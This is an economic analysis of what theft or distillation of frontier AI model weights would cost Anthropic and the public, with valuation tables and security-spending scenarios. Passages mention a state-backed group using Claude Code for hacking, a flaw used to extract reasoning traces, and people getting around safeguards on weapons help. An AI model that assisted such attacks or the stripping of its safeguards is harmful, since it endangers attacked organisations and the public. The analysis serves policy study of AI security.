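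On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. Alphabet fell 4.2% and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer at the time, fell 2.1%, while the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Shares in Meta, which gave away the weights of its own models, rose 1.9%.

Alphabet's and Microsoft's losses are a better guide to what a developer would lose than those of Nvidia, which sells chips to developers. Subtracting the market's return leaves abnormal returns of −2.7% for Alphabet and about −0.7% for Microsoft, or very roughly $65 billion and $20 billion. This understates their losses, because Nvidia made up perhaps 6% or 7% of the index and caused about 1.1 percentage points of its fall. But shares like these often move by 1.5% in a day for no obvious reason, so even Alphabet's fall is not statistically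 unusual.

The private developers' valuations soon rose. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, more than three times its valuation a year earlier. At the end of that month OpenAI agreed to raise money at a $300 billion valuation, up from $157 billion in October 2024. Customers had kept paying for better models even though a free one was only a few months behind the best.

Investors were reacting to the possibility that a good model is cheap to train, which would threaten every developer and the companies that sell them chips. DeepSeek had trained its own model, not stolen one. A theft of weights would not show investors how cheap training could be, because the original developer would still have paid the full cost of training. A spy agency would also keep its copy to itself, whereas DeepSeek gave R1 to everyone. The episode is relevant only to a theft in which the thief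 publishes the weights or sells access to them. Even then, the copy would match the developer's best model from the first day, so it could take more business than R1 did.

### Copying through outputs

A competitor can copy part of a model's ability without breaking into anything. In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.

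In February 2026, Anthropic made more detailed accusations, saying that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax. According to Zhou, Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that such copying could make its products less distinctive, let competitors offer similar ones more cheaply and reproduce its models' abilities without their safety controls.

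Security flaws can make distillation easier. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) describes a flaw in how OpenAI's systems shortened long conversations. Researchers at the security company Xint used the flaw to move reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working through a problem, from one model to another. These traces are especially useful for training because they contain the steps as well as the answer.

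No developer seems to have published an estimate of what distillation has cost it. The revenue of companies accused of distillation gives a rough upper limit on the sales they took directly. One of them, MiniMax, had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025. Even if Anthropic would otherwise have made all of those sales, it would have lost less than 2% of its revenue for the period. This limit excludes any revenue a developer loses if a free or cheap alternative forces it to charge its remaining customers less.

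Distillation can also reduce what a thief gains from the weights. If a rival can already get most of a model's ability by training on its answers, stealing the weights adds only the rest. That gain may be largest in areas where developers restrict their models' answers, such as finding security flaws or making weapons. In those areas, a copy would harm the public more than it would harm the developer's sales.

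### What a fall in Anthropic's value would be worth

The share-price studies offer another way to estimate the private cost. The average losses in the Council of Economic Advisers' sample were 0.8% for all incidents, 1.11% when the headline named a state and 6.32% for theft of intellectual property, though the last two figures are very rough.

Anthropic's value has also changed quickly. It was $965 billion in May 2026. In November, Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) specifies that this figure is fully diluted, meaning it counts the shares that would exist if everyone entitled to new shares, such as employees with stock options, received them. By 3 December the price had reached about $122 a share, for a total of nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC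 Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

If a security measure lowers the annual chance of theft by five percentage points, its yearly value to the owners is 5% of what they would lose from a theft.

| Fall in value | Loss at $965 billion | Yearly value of the measure | Loss at $2.2 trillion | Yearly value of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | $7.7 billion | $0.39 billion | $17.6 billion | $0.88 billion |
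| 1.11% | $10.7 billion | $0.54 billion | $24.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 6.32% | $61.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $139 billion | $7.0 billion |

The smallest of these sums, $390 million, would employ about 780 engineers for a year at $500,000 each, five times as many as Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy in the spring. A loss that investors would hardly notice can therefore justify a security budget far larger than most companies have.

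The choice of share count also matters. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) gives a value of just over $1.3 trillion at about $97 a share, which implies about 13 billion shares, while a value of $1.5 trillion at $83 implies 18 billion. On the lower count, the company was worth about $1.6 trillion on 3 December. The fully diluted figure is better for measuring incentives, because employees with options also lose money when the shares fall.

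The larger losses in December's columns need more caution. The consequences of theft had not changed since May, but multiplying the same percentages by a higher valuation more than doubled the estimated loss. This scaling is right if a theft would cost the company a fixed share of its future profits, but repair bills and most fines don't grow with the share price.

### Which percentage is realistic

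A 6.32% loss would require serious commercial harm. At Anthropic's May valuation, it would be $61 billion. If sales stayed at their third-quarter rate, a copy of the model would have to take a fifth of them for nine years to cause a loss that large. If sales grew quickly, it would take fewer years.

There are good reasons to expect a loss of that order if a competitor gets the weights. Anthropic sells little besides its models, whereas General Electric or Microsoft could lose a valuable secret and still have dozens of other products. The companies that suffered most from trade-secret theft, such as American Superconductor, also depended on one technology. Espionage victims' shares lost far more than 6.32% in Kao and Tadepalli's study, although revenue fell less in industries that, like AI, spend heavily on research.

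A state has less reason to compete with Anthropic for customers. It may want the model for intelligence work, weapons research or hacking, and selling access would reveal the theft. If it passed the weights to its own companies, they might sell mostly in markets where Anthropic has no business to lose. For example, Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. In the United States, Anthropic could ask a court to stop anyone using the stolen model.

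The public may also never hear about the theft. Now that Anthropic is listed, Item 1.05 requires it to report a material incident, but it would first have to notice the theft and judge it material. The attorney general can authorize a delay if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to report the theft of a leading model's weights to state officials only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

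If the theft did become public, customers might not see a safer rival to switch to. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all had secrets or systems exposed, and a spy agency that broke into one of them might well have broken into the others.

If four thefts in five stayed secret and cost the developer $20 million each, while one in five led to the full $28.3 billion of losses, the expected private cost per theft would be about $5.7 billion, or 0.6% of May's valuation. It would be $1.4 billion if one theft in 20 led to the full losses, and $14 billion if one in two did. For theft by states, a cost below 0.8% of the valuation therefore seems more likely than one near 6%, while theft by a commercial rival could plausibly cost several percent.

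### Harm to everyone else

The harm to other people could be large in the cases that cost the developer least. A state that used a stolen model only for hacking would take no sales from Anthropic, but the companies and agencies it broke into would have to pay for the damage.

One such campaign has already taken place without stolen weights. According to Zhou, Anthropic's prospectus describes how a Chinese state-backed group used Claude Code in September 2025 to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic noticed the activity because the hackers were using its service, and it banned their accounts. With their own copy of the weights, the hackers could have run the model on computers that Anthropic couldn't monitor.

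Anthropic also told investors that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Safeguards block many requests for this help, though the company acknowledged that people have got around them. A thief with the weights could retrain the model to answer these requests. States that already have weapons programmes may gain little from it, so the greater danger is that the weights spread from the first thief to terrorists or criminals.

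Nobody has a good estimate of these harms, so the figures here are only rough. If a stolen model caused a tenth as much damage in a year as the Council attributed to all malicious cyber activity in 2016, Americans would lose about $6 billion to $11 billion. The developer would lose about the same amount from a 1% fall in its value, so the social cost, which includes the developer's loss, would be roughly twice the private cost.

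Rare disasters could make the ratio much larger. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If the theft of a model raised the chance of a similar disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost would be $16 billion, and if it raised the chance by one percentage point, $160 billion. These figures cover only the United States and leave out any effect on the balance of military power.

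Only harm that would not have happened without the theft counts. Hackers can already use free models, which are some months behind the best ones, and many states can train their own. If a free model with the same abilities appears six months after the theft, most of the additional criminal use happens in those six months. Having the model six months early could still matter a great deal to a military, and a developer that learns a rival state has caught up may rush its next model and take less care over safety.

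Some of the developer's loss may benefit other people. If a rival sells the stolen model for half the price, customers keep part of the money that Anthropic would have earned. The private cost could then exceed the social cost, at least for a while, and the developer would have more reason to protect its weights than the public would. In the long run customers could lose too, because developers would spend less on training models that others can steal.

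### When a developer spends too little

Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance of theft each year and can buy five security measures. Each measure costs more per percentage point of risk removed than the one before it.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Cut in yearly chance of theft | Worth buying if a theft would cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | 5 points | $2 billion |
| B | $300 million | 4 points | $7.5 billion |
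| C | $540 million | 3 points | $18 billion |
| D | $1.5 billion | 3 points | $50 billion |
| E | $4 billion | 2 points | $200 billion |

If a theft would cost the developer 1.11% of a $965 billion valuation, or $10.7 billion, the developer will buy A and B. It would then spend $400 million a year and still face an 11% chance of theft. Whether that spending is too little depends on the social cost of a theft.

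| Social cost of a theft | Multiple of the private cost | Measures worth buying for society | Yearly loss to society if the developer stops at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | 1.1 | A and B | None |
| $25 billion | 2.3 | A to C | $0.2 billion |
| $100 billion | 9.3 | A to D | $4.0 billion |
| $500 billion | 47 | A to E | $34 billion |

The last column is the harm that the missing measures would have prevented on average, minus their cost. In the first row, the theft does $1.3 billion of harm to other people, but counting that harm would not justify any further measure, so the developer still makes the right choice. In the last row, the developer makes the same choice and society loses $34 billion a year.

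A higher private cost narrows the gap. If the developer stood to lose 6.32%, or $61 billion, it would buy A to D, which would be enough if the social cost were $100 billion. If the social cost were $500 billion, only E would be missing, and the yearly loss would fall to $6 billion. Anthropic's rising share price has a similar effect. At a valuation of $2.2 trillion, a fall of 1.11% is $24.4 billion, so the developer would add C. But companies become more valuable partly because their models become more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if stolen, so the social cost may grow at least as fast as the private cost.

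Defending against a determined state is probably one of the expensive measures. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. It intended the new security standard to stop criminals, most corporate spies and states that hack many targets at once, but excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. A company that expected most of its own losses to come from commercial theft would set roughly the same limit, although a shortage of proven defences against states could lead to the same decision.

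### Insurance and control of the company

Anthropic has told investors about the danger. About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in its prospectus deal with risks. In them, according to Zhou, the company describes model weights as valuable targets for state-backed espionage and warns that failing to keep foreign states away from its technology, or appearing to fail, could lead to regulatory action, a damaged reputation and lost business. Investors who bought shares in November could therefore allow for the possibility of theft, but a general warning does little to help them estimate its likelihood.

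Insurance is unlikely to cover the largest losses. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could pay for a catastrophic AI incident. The warning was about harm from AI in general, not stolen weights specifically. If insurers can't pay, the developer bears more of its own loss and has more reason to prevent a theft.

A lack of insurance is mostly bad for people outside the company. A developer can't pay more than it owns, so victims bear any harm beyond that even if a court finds the developer liable. The court might instead decide that the thief, not the developer, caused the harm. In both cases, the developer has no financial reason to worry about the harm it wouldn't pay for.

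Shareholders who wanted better security would also have trouble forcing Anthropic to provide it. According to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, its seven founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. After a theft, outside shareholders could sell their shares, but they couldn't vote out the founders or the board. Nor could another company buy Anthropic and replace its managers without the founders' agreement.

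This arrangement weakens shareholder pressure. The founders could buy measures C and D even if shareholders complained that they cost more than they saved, and could equally ignore shareholders who thought the company was taking too many risks. The outcome depends on how much the founders and trustees care about harm to outsiders. Anthropic is legally a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will make much difference to safety. He notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and regards it as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

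The special share carries no right to profits, but the founders and staff own ordinary shares, so they would still lose money if the share price fell. Employees may also leave if their shares stop growing in value, but a 1% fall is much too small to cause that at a company whose shares rose 9% in one day in December.

Outsiders also cannot easily enforce the public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how the directors balance these interests if they own shares worth at least $2 million. People who own no shares cannot bring such a suit, even if a thief has used the company's model to harm them.
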